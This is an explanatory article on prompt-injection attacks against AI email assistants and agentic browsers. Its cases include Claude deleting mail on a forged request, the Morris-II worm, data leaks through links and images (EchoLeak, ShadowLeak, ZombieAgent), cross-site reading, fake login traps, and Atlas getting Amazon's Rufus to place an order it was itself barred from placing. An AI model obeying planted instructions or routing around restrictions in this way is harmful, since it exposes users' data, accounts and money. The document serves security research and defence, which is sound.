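An assistant that works in a mailbox can often delete messages as well as write them. Anthropic tested this before giving outside users its browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome, in a trial for 1,000 subscribers announced on 26 August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes one attack that had succeeded.

The test email imitated a message from the user's employer. It asked the user to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude read it while processing the inbox, then selected and deleted the user's emails without asking, citing the security team's request.

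Anthropic ran all its tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude works with fewer confirmation prompts, so the result does not show that a user with the ordinary settings would have lost the mail. It does show a weakness in letting the model decide when to ask for confirmation. The attacker wrote the email to influence that decision. It said Claude did not need to check with the user, and Claude went ahead without checking. Nylas recommends enforcing the rules for sending in ordinary program code outside the model, because injected text can override a rule in the model's instructions. The same reasoning applies to deletion.

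Anthropic revised the general instructions that Claude receives before the user's, adding guidance on sensitive data and actions. It blocked Claude from some categories of website, such as financial services. It also began building classifiers, which are separate programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. Users could control which sites Claude had access to, and in the ordinary mode Claude would ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data.

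With the new defences, Claude identified the same email as a likely phishing attempt and did not act on it. Across its whole set of attacks, however, Anthropic reports that the defences only cut the success rate by about half. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. Two days earlier, he had predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension would prove "fatally flawed".

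Deletion could also make a sent message harder to discover. The hotel user learned about the email to the friend from the sent folder. If an assistant followed an instruction to send a message and then delete the copy in the sent folder, the user would have to find out from the recipient. Anthropic's example did not combine sending and deletion.

### Instructions that spread from one mailbox to another

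A message written under an attacker's influence can contain the attacker's instruction. If the recipient also has an assistant, that assistant reads the instruction and may put it into its own messages. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the first step in 2023, when their mock email assistant forwarded planted text to everyone in an address book.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) develops the idea into an attack called Morris-II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris-II is a piece of text that depends on assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants keep a searchable store of documents, which can include old emails, and add the relevant ones to the context window when they write something new.

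The attack begins when someone sends an email containing a malicious instruction. The email enters the store of messages that the recipient's assistant searches. When the assistant later retrieves it while writing to someone else, the instruction makes the assistant carry out a harmful task and copy the instruction into the new message. That message enters the next person's store, and the process repeats. Nobody has to click on anything, and the first email can sit unused until a related subject comes up.

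*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a conference version of the research, describes tests in which a worm spread among AI email assistants. Each compromised assistant compromised 20 more within the first one to three days. The worm could promote content, distribute propaganda and extract confidential data.

That rate comes from a test population in which everyone used an AI email assistant. An outbreak grows only if each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average. If just one recipient in forty had a vulnerable assistant and everything else stayed the same, the average would fall from 20 to 0.5, and the worm would die out. The worm's spread therefore depends heavily on how many people let assistants read and answer their mail.

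A worm can keep spreading through a mix of assistants even if it would die out among any one kind. Suppose there are two kinds, and each infected assistant passes the instruction to an average of 0.5 assistants of its own kind and 0.6 of the other. Neither kind could sustain the worm alone, because 0.5 is below one. Together they produce 1.1 new infections for each old one, so new infections grow by 10% each round. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses invented figures to work through a less symmetrical case and calculates a growth factor of 1.092. In that example, isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what they keep in storage lowers the factor to 0.381.

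#### Work since 2024

*Invitation Is All You Need!*, a 2025 investigation of Google's widely used Gemini assistant, demonstrates an email that caused Gemini to leak the subject of another email through a web address. It also outlines, but does not demonstrate, how an attacker could extend this into a worm by collecting the victim's contacts in the same way and emailing them the same instruction.

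Other research describes worms that spread without email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that crossed between different agent frameworks, the software used to build agents, without any human interaction. It spread through files that agents save and later reload, so the instruction could return after the original conversation ended. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey that divides attacks into stages, includes a worm called AgentHopper that spread among AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. Two of the three worms in the survey completed five stages, a better record than any other type of attack, though three is a very small sample.

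All of these results come from research. Matsuoka treats Morris-II as evidence that such spread is feasible, not as a worm seen on public email systems. A worm on those systems would have to get past mail filters and work on many different assistants. Some assistants would ignore the instruction or report it, as some models did with the hidden text in the invoice fraud.

Reviewing every draft would slow a worm but might not stop it. A reviewer can reject a strange request or an unknown recipient, but cannot see an instruction in invisible text. Matsuoka notes that agents able only to draft text can still carry a worm while agents with more authority do the damage. Software could help by removing invisible text from outgoing messages, as Trent recommends doing with incoming mail before a model reads it. Without that step, the hotel user might correct every visible word of the email to the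 friend and still pass on the booking agent's instruction to an assistant that has permission to book.

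## Fetching links and the leaking of private data

An assistant that can open links can send a user's data to a stranger, even without an email account. Opening a link sends a request to a web server, and the model can put private data in the link's address. Unlike an email, which leaves a copy in the sent folder, a fetched link may leave nothing that the user would think to check.

Suppose the hotel user's assistant can retrieve links, and the user asks what breakfast costs. The user's travel dates and phone number are already in the context window. In hidden text, the booking agent claims that the current price is on another page, whose address must include the dates and number. When the assistant requests that address, the agent's server records the dates and number and returns a page with the correct price, which the assistant gives to the user.

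### How a request carries data out

Private data usually enters the context window for good reasons. The user types it, or the assistant loads it from memory, an inbox or a document to answer a question. Text on a page then influences which address the model chooses, and the harness sends the request, usually without showing it to the user. The server's reply also enters the context window and can contain new instructions. Whoever runs the server can write them after reading the first request.

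Pictures can leak data even when the assistant isn't browsing the web. When ChatGPT loaded Permiso's picture, the server received only an IP address and a few technical details, because the researchers had written the picture's address in advance. But if the model writes the address, it can include a line from the user's email, and the chat window sends that line to the server when it loads the picture. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and also to Microsoft. Microsoft blocked such pictures in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first partial protection in December.

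Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a link as soon as it appears in a message, to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor warns that an assistant replying through such an app can therefore leak data through a link even if nobody clicks it.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a request like this goes unnoticed. They put a made-up secret into the context window of a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and had it summarise pages containing planted instructions. In 423 of 480 runs (88 percent), the model sent a request to the researchers' collection server. In 95 percent of those runs, the answer a user would have read looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the model never contacted the server.

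The attack was easy by design. The model had almost no instructions beyond how to use its tools, so commercial assistants should not be expected to leak at the same rate. The 95 percent figure is more worrying because it suggests checking an assistant's answers would miss most leaks of this kind.

Filters that inspect each request can also miss a leak. In half of the runs, the planted text contained instructions to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately, so that no single request contained all of it. This made the attack less reliable, with at least one request getting through in 77 percent of these runs, compared with 99 percent when the model could send the secret whole.

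### Leaks that researchers found in products

In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files, leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email was worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then put sensitive details into the address of a picture in its answer, and the app loaded the picture automatically. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the user saw at most a broken image.

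Microsoft had two more protections. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The app loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. This service passed the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

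*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a different chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in the same product family a year later. According to The Next Web, an attacker could steal a user's emails, calendar entries and files after the user clicked just one link to a genuine Microsoft address.

In EchoLeak, the user's own app made the request, while *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a leak in which OpenAI's servers made it. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and writes a report. Radware connected it to a Gmail inbox and planted an email about a staff restructuring. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another message and opened a web address that included both. ChatGPT showed the user nothing, and an employer's network monitoring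 could not have caught the request because it never passed through the employer's network.

The agent refused Radware's direct instructions and several disguised ones. The researchers made progress by asking the agent about its capabilities, which revealed the tool it used to open pages. ChatGPT's displayed reasoning also helped them understand what the agent was doing at each stage. The attack worked when they had the agent encode the data first, so that the request contained no recognisable name or address. Radware reports that this version succeeded in every repeated test, but does not say how many tests it ran.

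Planted instructions can also arrive inside a link. In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) put them in the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign, which normally makes the browser jump to a place on the page. Browsers do not send the fragment to the website, so neither the site nor a company's network filter can inspect it. Several AI browsers nevertheless gave their assistants the full address, including the fragment. An attacker could therefore add instructions to the address of a bank's real site, and a user who followed the link would arrive at the bank's unaltered page.

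Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, tested this on demonstration sites. When a user of Perplexity's agentic browser Comet asked about a loan, the assistant contacted the attacker's server in the background and included the user's account details in the address. Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome did not fetch anything on their own but repeated false statements and links from the fragment. The attack did not work on Claude for Chrome or Atlas.

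Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. Trail of Bits ran the tests in April 2025 and described them in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026. In each attack, a user asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the page's author. The auditors used false directions for summarising the page, invented security checks, and text made to look like a message from the system or the user.

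One of the pages presented its text as split into several parts. One part redirected to Gmail, where the user was logged in, so the assistant collected the user's email as if it belonged to the article. It then put the email into the URL of a page that supposedly joined the parts. A redirect can therefore bring private data into the context window after such an attack has begun.

Another attack depended on spelling mistakes that the auditors had accidentally made in a fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The assistant's ability to spot fake warnings would therefore be hard to rely on as a defence.

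| Leak | Product | When the vendor learned of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Comet audit | Comet | April 2025 | Closed before launch, according to Perplexity |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | Fixed in early August 2025 |
| HashJack | Comet | 30 July 2025 | Fixed on 18 November 2025 |
| HashJack | Copilot in Edge | 20 August 2025 | Fixed by 27 October 2025 |
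| HashJack | Gemini in Chrome | 23 August 2025 | Google called it intended behaviour; still open on 25 November 2025 |

Apart from the audit, the fixes took between about seven weeks and four months. Users could do little in the meantime because they did not know about the flaws and would have seen nothing unusual.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published five days after EchoLeak became public in June 2025, explains that such leaks are possible when an assistant has all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with no private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only trusted text receives no hostile instructions. A planted instruction can still mislead an assistant that has no way to send data out, but it cannot make the assistant leak the data.

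A browsing assistant usually meets the whole condition, because it reads the open web by sending requests. Even without a connected mailbox, it has access to the conversation, which may include travel dates, a diagnosis or a salary.

The trifecta makes theft possible but not certain, as Radware's failed attempts show. It also covers only data theft. The agent that sent a resignation letter to the chief executive did serious harm without giving the attacker any information.

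Willison's article lists fourteen earlier cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others, going back to April 2023. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. This channel is often the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, and removing it does not depend on the model's judgement.

Lan and colleagues compared written warnings with a software block that allowed requests only to a short list of approved sites, using 30 runs for each defence. With no defence, the model leaked the secret in every run. An instruction never to obey web content reduced this to 20 runs. Labels marking the page as untrusted made no difference on their own, but the labels and the instruction together reduced leaks to 17 runs. With the block, the model still tried to send the secret in every run, but none of the requests got through.

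### Checking an address before opening it

The approved list worked in that test because the attacker's site was not on it. But approved sites can also pass data on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Willison has collected other examples, including an expired web domain that Salesforce's software still trusted and that researchers were able to register. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker's form could collect the user's emails. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could connect to Anthropic's servers, and an attacker with an account there could have it upload the user's files.

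OpenAI gives two more reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites have links that forward the visitor somewhere else, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, so people may learn to click through warnings without reading them.

The defence that OpenAI described on 28 January 2026 therefore checks the exact address. A crawler, a program that collects public web pages, builds an index of addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. Before an agent fetches an address automatically, the software looks it up in this index. An address that the crawler has already found is unlikely to contain this user's private data, so the agent may open it. If the address is not in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include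 information from the conversation. OpenAI says that in some cases the user also sees the information that the request would transmit.

The check would stop the booking agent's first attempt, because an address that combines these dates with this telephone number has probably never appeared on the public web. But OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false claims or hostile instructions.

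The check also has to run wherever the product can make a request. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI's earlier version of the check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and that some developers at the company may not know to use the new one.

### What the choice of address reveals

Even if the model cannot write data into an address, it can leak data by choosing which address to open. An attacker can assign a meaning to each of several addresses and check the server's log to see which one the model opened.

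Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that leaked private data through the links ChatGPT opened. After an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it was given. Radware's planted email therefore listed a complete address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only if they are in a well-known public index or the user has provided them.

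The index makes the attack harder because every address on the attacker's list must already be in it. But Rehberger points out that a larger website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough for one for each letter of the alphabet and each digit. OpenAI also acknowledges this gap in its technical paper on the check.

When an assistant chooses which of N addresses to fetch, its choice can reveal up to log2(N) bits of private data, and k such choices can reveal up to k × log2(N) bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

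| Addresses to choose from | Most bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a ten-digit telephone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 34 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 2 |

Two fetches from a list of 1,024 addresses can carry 20 bits. They distinguish 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possibilities, slightly more than the million possible values of the six-digit codes that many services send to confirm a login.

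These figures are upper limits. To reach them, the model would have to apply a list of 1,024 assignments without a mistake, and the small model that Lan and colleagues tested failed more often when it had to send a secret in only four pieces. The attacks researchers have demonstrated use one address per character, which wastes capacity but is easier for a model to follow.

Willison (2026) describes an attack from July 2026. Claude's fetch tool could not open addresses that the model had composed, but it could open those that the user had typed or a web search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop whose pages had a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, counts 27 links on each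 page and estimates that roughly 30 fetches could carry about 143 bits.

Anthropic responded by removing the tool's ability to follow links on pages it has fetched. This closes the channel but makes the tool less useful, since it can no longer go from a hotel's front page to its price list unless the user supplies that page's address or a search returns it.

Limiting the number of fetches would reduce the leak more efficiently than shortening the list of addresses. Cutting the list from 1,024 addresses to 32 only halves the number of bits that can leak, and so does allowing one fetch instead of two.

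Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or giving it a stored copy the second time. This would hamper an attack that needs to repeat letters, but it would hardly protect the six-digit code. With 1,024 addresses, an attacker could still use 1,047,552 ordered pairs of different addresses, more than the million possible codes. If the requests also arrived out of order, only 523,776 pairs would be distinguishable, and the attacker would have to choose between about two possible codes. ZombieAgent avoided both problems by using separate addresses for each position in the text. With sixty addresses, ten for each digit of the code, an attacker could read it without repeated visits and with the requests arriving in any order.

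An assistant can leak a small secret by opening a single public page. Suppose the hotel user has told the assistant the most they would pay per night, and the booking agent's website has sixteen public pages, one for each price range. The hidden text contains an instruction to open the page that matches the user's limit. That one fetch reveals up to four bits, and the address passes the check because it has been public for years. A person comparing hotels might open the same page, but they would know they were showing the booking agent their budget. Here the assistant reveals it without the user knowing, and the booking agent can quote a price just below the limit.

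## Actions across tabs and logged-in accounts

An assistant that works in the user's own browser can do much of what the user can do on every site where they are logged in. It needs no separate connection to a mailbox or a bank, because the browser already holds the logins. If a page misleads the assistant, whoever wrote the page can reach the user's accounts on unrelated sites, a kind of access that browsers have blocked for about three decades.

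### How browsers keep websites apart

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests to that site. The site recognises the user by the cookie, so it doesn't ask for the password again. Any software that can send requests with the cookie and read the replies can therefore use the account.

Most websites also run JavaScript code in the visitor's browser. Without restrictions, code on a dubious site could load the visitor's bank in the background, with the bank's cookie attached, and read the balance. The same-origin policy prevents this. An origin is the combination of protocol (such as https), host name and port number in a web address. Two pages of one travel site usually share an origin, while the travel site and a bank do not. Code from one origin cannot read or change a page from another.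 When one page displays another origin's page inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements, the visitor sees both, but code in one still cannot read the other unless the other's owner has allowed it.

The same-origin policy restricts the code of web pages, not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into a form in another. Agentic browsers give their assistants much the same freedom because useful tasks, such as copying a flight's arrival time from an email into a hotel booking, often involve several sites. But text on a page can influence what the assistant copies and where it puts it. As Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the separation between sites is then only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

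### From a Reddit thread to the user's email

Brave demonstrated the problem in August 2025 on Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked the button for a summary. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. Without further action from the user, Comet's assistant went to the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

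The attacker needed no website or server, because both the instructions and the stolen data passed through Reddit. A list of approved sites might not have stopped the attack, since it might well include Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity. Services email login codes to check that the person logging in controls the mailbox, but the code gave no protection here because the assistant had access to the mailbox.

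Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, about three months after Trail of Bits had shown Perplexity similar thefts from Gmail in an audit. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked, but after publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own agent, which gave it a reason to publicise the flaw, though Perplexity had acknowledged the report.

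### What seven agentic browsers could read and do

Brave's demonstration covered one product, but in late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested seven, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode. They set up pages on two domains about an invented person, Alice, each naming different animals that she likes. One page mentioned cats and displayed a frame from the other domain that mentioned horses. An assistant that named both animals when asked about the page had read across the boundary between the two sites. Further pages tested other tabs, hidden text, password fields and forms.

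The researchers counted a behaviour if they saw it at least once, and repeated each failed attempt at least three times in new chats. They ran Atlas's agent mode with access to the user's logins, and set Claude for Chrome to act without asking.

| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read another site's tab | Read a masked password | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed what the page instructed |
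|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
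| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The vendors evidently had no common rule. Copilot in Edge read tabs from different sites without asking but did not seem to detect frames, even those from the same site. Comet did roughly the reverse. Every assistant read the page as the logged-in user would see it, including text the user had not scrolled to. Atlas and Claude also read an element that the page's code had hidden.

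The last column shows a weaker test than a real attack, because the user had told the assistant to do whatever the page specified. Even so, only Atlas complied.

#### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one attack from start to finish, on Atlas in agent mode. The attacker's page displayed a frame from another site and contained a form, with an instruction to put the summary into it. When the user opened the page and asked for a summary, the agent read the frame along with the rest of the page and typed its summary into the form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. This gave the attacker text from the frame that the same-origin policy stops the page's own code from reading.

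This version has limited practical use because many sites with private content block other sites from displaying them in frames, and browsers often withhold cookies there. The researchers therefore also tested the reverse attack, with the instructions in the frame and the private content on the surrounding page. This is a more realistic danger because advertisements commonly appear in frames on pages where people are logged in. A malicious advertisement could take what the page displays or, if the assistant reads form fields, what the user has typed.

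Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read a frame from another site and type into a page, which are the preconditions for the same theft. The researchers found no instruction that worked on any of the three, but they tried only simple ones because they aimed to study the browsers rather than develop better injections.

The same three products and Atlas also met the preconditions for what the researchers call cross-origin action forgery, in which text from one site causes the assistant to act on another, for example by submitting a form. Claude for Chrome carried the greatest risk because it is an extension with access to every site and could insert JavaScript into pages. The browser treats inserted code as the site's own, so the same-origin policy gives no protection against it. In a demonstration, an instruction in a frame led Claude to change the surrounding page with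 such code, but only after the user had confirmed the step.

An assistant's memory of earlier chats also creates a risk, even without a planted instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats about other sites, and near the end of the tests Comet correctly listed animals from several of the Alice pages. Suppose a user asks about a fake bank page and the assistant recognises it as fraudulent. If the user asks for the bank's telephone number weeks later, the assistant may give the fraudulent one because it no longer connects the number with that page. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but they had seen ChatGPT confuse which remembered text belonged to which page.

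#### What an agent cannot do and what it declines to do

Firefox's assistant could not have leaked the frame's contents, no matter how an attacker worded the page. When the user clicked the summary button, Firefox wrote a prompt containing only the outer page's text, so the model never received the frame. The user could see that prompt in the chat. The model also could not click or type, which prevented it from filling in forms for the user.

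Claude, Comet and Gemini could type into pages but declined to when the page told them to. One refusal read, "I cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content", though the software did not prevent the agent from following them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress the difference between refusing and being unable to act, because a better-worded instruction may overcome a refusal but not a missing ability. Their tests recorded only what each agent did, so it remains uncertain which of these explains the behavior of several products. Copilot's replies suggested that it never received frames. ChatGPT outside agent mode sometimes included framed text in early trials and later stopped, which suggests that the model could read it throughout.

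When an assistant lacks an ability, that protects users only until the vendor adds it. In the researchers' earlier experiments, Gemini could not type into web pages, but an update in late January 2026 introduced auto browse, which let it do so.

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers describe their attack on Atlas as complete but call its injection simplified. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise the public to be cautious with all such features, and they single out Claude for Chrome because it can insert code.

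### Where data crosses a boundary

In January 2026, Trail of Bits, the security company that audited Comet, published a more general account of the problem. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the conversation with the assistant, the servers of the company that runs the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Every tool the assistant has moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits groups the harmful movements into four classes.

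| Class | What moves | Example from the company's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the conversation | A planted document led the assistant to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the conversation | The assistant opened a site where the user was logged in and read the user's name |
| Reverse context in | Data from the conversation changes something on a website or in the browser | The assistant opened a link that logged the user in to the attacker's account |
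| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | The assistant opened an address that contained the user's name |

Attackers combine these three classes. Injection and context out together leak the conversation, and adding context in lets the attacker first choose what to bring into it. Brave's demonstration used all three. The Reddit comment was the injection, the login code was the private data brought in, and the public reply was the way out. The three classes correspond to the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

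The addition is "reverse context in", which covers harm that can occur even if nothing leaves the user's accounts, such as an unwanted order or, in another example from Trail of Bits, a browsing history filled with illegal sites. The harm is less obvious in the login example, where the assistant silently logs the user in to someone else's account. The user may then type private information there, believing the account is their own.

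Trail of Bits found these flaws in several agentic browsers but does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It reports no success rates. The company says the thefts from logged-in sites were possible because the browsers were designed to attach the user's cookies to the assistant's requests. It compares the result to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one site causes a visitor's browser to send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Existing defences against that attack do not detect the assistant's actions, because the assistant operates the site from inside, as a user would.

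Private data can also come from sites that do not seem private. In one test, the assistant searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the results and sent it to the attacker. Trail of Bits also warns that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who can direct the assistant to a chosen page could then attack the browser itself.

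Separating websites would not stop every theft. In another test, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram containing instructions for the assistant. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the assistant followed those instructions and collected contact names and pieces of other messages, which it could send out through Instagram's own chat. This all happened within one origin, so even an assistant bound by the same-origin policy could have done it. The same risk exists on any site that shows one user's text to another, including travel sites with descriptions from hotels.

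### Luring the assistant into a false login

All these attacks rely on sessions the user has already opened. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a page could instead get an assistant to enter the user's details in a fake login form. They copied 80 real web pages, including travel and shopping pages, and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks from an existing collection. To each copy they added a pop-up with text that made logging in seem necessary to continue, a login button and a close button. The login button led to a form on a page the researchers controlled.

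The researchers had a language model write the pop-up's statement to suit each page rather than the user's task, because a real attacker would not know the task. Two other models then tested the statement. If both chose to log in, it was ready to use. Otherwise, the program revised it and tried again.

Browser-Use agents running on four different models clicked the false login in an average of 93 percent of runs. They went on to enter private details in 86 percent of runs, which is the attack success rate. With each model, the attack on every page succeeded at least once within nine attempts. When GPT-4o was tested across three agent designs, the success rate averaged 79 percent and ranged from 68 to 89 percent.

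Some models seem to have been easier to exploit because they were good at finishing tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always completed the form once they had clicked. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked almost as readily but more often left the form incomplete or returned to the user's task, which looks more like failure to follow through than caution. Adding defences to the user's task, adding them to the agent's instructions, and checking the agent's actions all reduced leaks but did not eliminate them.

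The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had given every agent made-up personal details as background for the task, so each had something to disclose. The attacker also controlled the whole page, so a user would first have to reach a convincing copy. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and newer models may do better. None of the tests used a commercial agentic browser with its vendor's protections.

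A password manager would have withheld a saved password on such a page because the web address would not match the stored one. An assistant that has received the password as text does not make this check automatically. It is therefore safest if the model never receives the password.

### Purchases and stolen accounts

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has described the broadest set of attacks on commercial products. It calls them PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a fraud that persuades people to run a harmful command to fix a fake error. In PleaseFix, the assistant takes the harmful step instead of the user. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reported the first cases, in which Comet's assistant could copy files from the user's computer to an attacker and take over a password manager.

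In August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Zenity extended the research to other products. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning the user never clicks anything the attacker provides, though the user still has to give the assistant a task that brings it to the planted text.

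#### An order that Atlas would not place itself

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two attacks on Atlas that began with a comment on the social network X. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. The comment sent Atlas to a page with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the user's contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

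In the other, Atlas went to Amazon, put goods in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had restricted the agent from pressing the final purchase button, but Atlas instead asked Rufus, the shopping assistant built into Amazon's site, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

The restriction blocked one way of buying something, but the agent still had another. Amazon's assistant had no reason to refuse the request, since it came from a logged-in customer. Reliably blocking the purchase would have required a limit that applied however the order was placed, such as an approval that only the user could give.

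#### A mailbox that opens other accounts

The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, Claude ran the attacker's code in the logged-in browser. The code sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker and could share every file in Google Drive. Zenity then took over the user's Slack and X accounts by starting a login or password reset and having Claude pass on the codes that arrived by email. Brave had used the same weakness in 2025.

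Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* that the attack worked even in the mode in which Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity also took over the user's Claude.ai account, which gave it access to the chat history, uploaded files and connected services.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner had identified Claude's ability to insert code as dangerous, but they had no injection that used it, as Zenity's attack does. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, around the time of the university tests, so a working attack apparently existed while the simpler attempts were failing. An assistant's refusal of a crude instruction is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a skilled attacker.

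Anthropic classified the reports as "informative". OpenAI received the report on Atlas in January and acknowledged it. SecurityWeek reported in August that neither company had fixed the flaws. By then, Perplexity had blocked Comet's assistant from opening files on the user's computer, which ended that particular theft. Antipov writes that hard limits like this held up better than filters and confirmation prompts, which Zenity repeatedly got around.

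Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, and its demonstrations show what is possible without showing how often attempts succeed. But they cover several products and produced obviously harmful results, including an order sent to a stranger's address.

### What has happened to the products since

Atlas closed days after Zenity's presentation, ending attacks on that browser, but people can still use ChatGPT to act on websites in three places. These differ in how much of the user's own browsing the assistant can access.

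The ChatGPT extension for Chrome comes closest to Atlas because it works in the browser where the user is already logged in. According to OpenAI, the extension can fill out forms on the open page, and Chrome may ask the user during installation to let it read and change their data on all websites. The ChatGPT desktop app has its own browser, which keeps its cookies and history separate from those of the user's usual browser. But OpenAI also offers autofill, password management and work across several tabs in it, and users who log in to their accounts there bring those accounts within the assistant's reach again.

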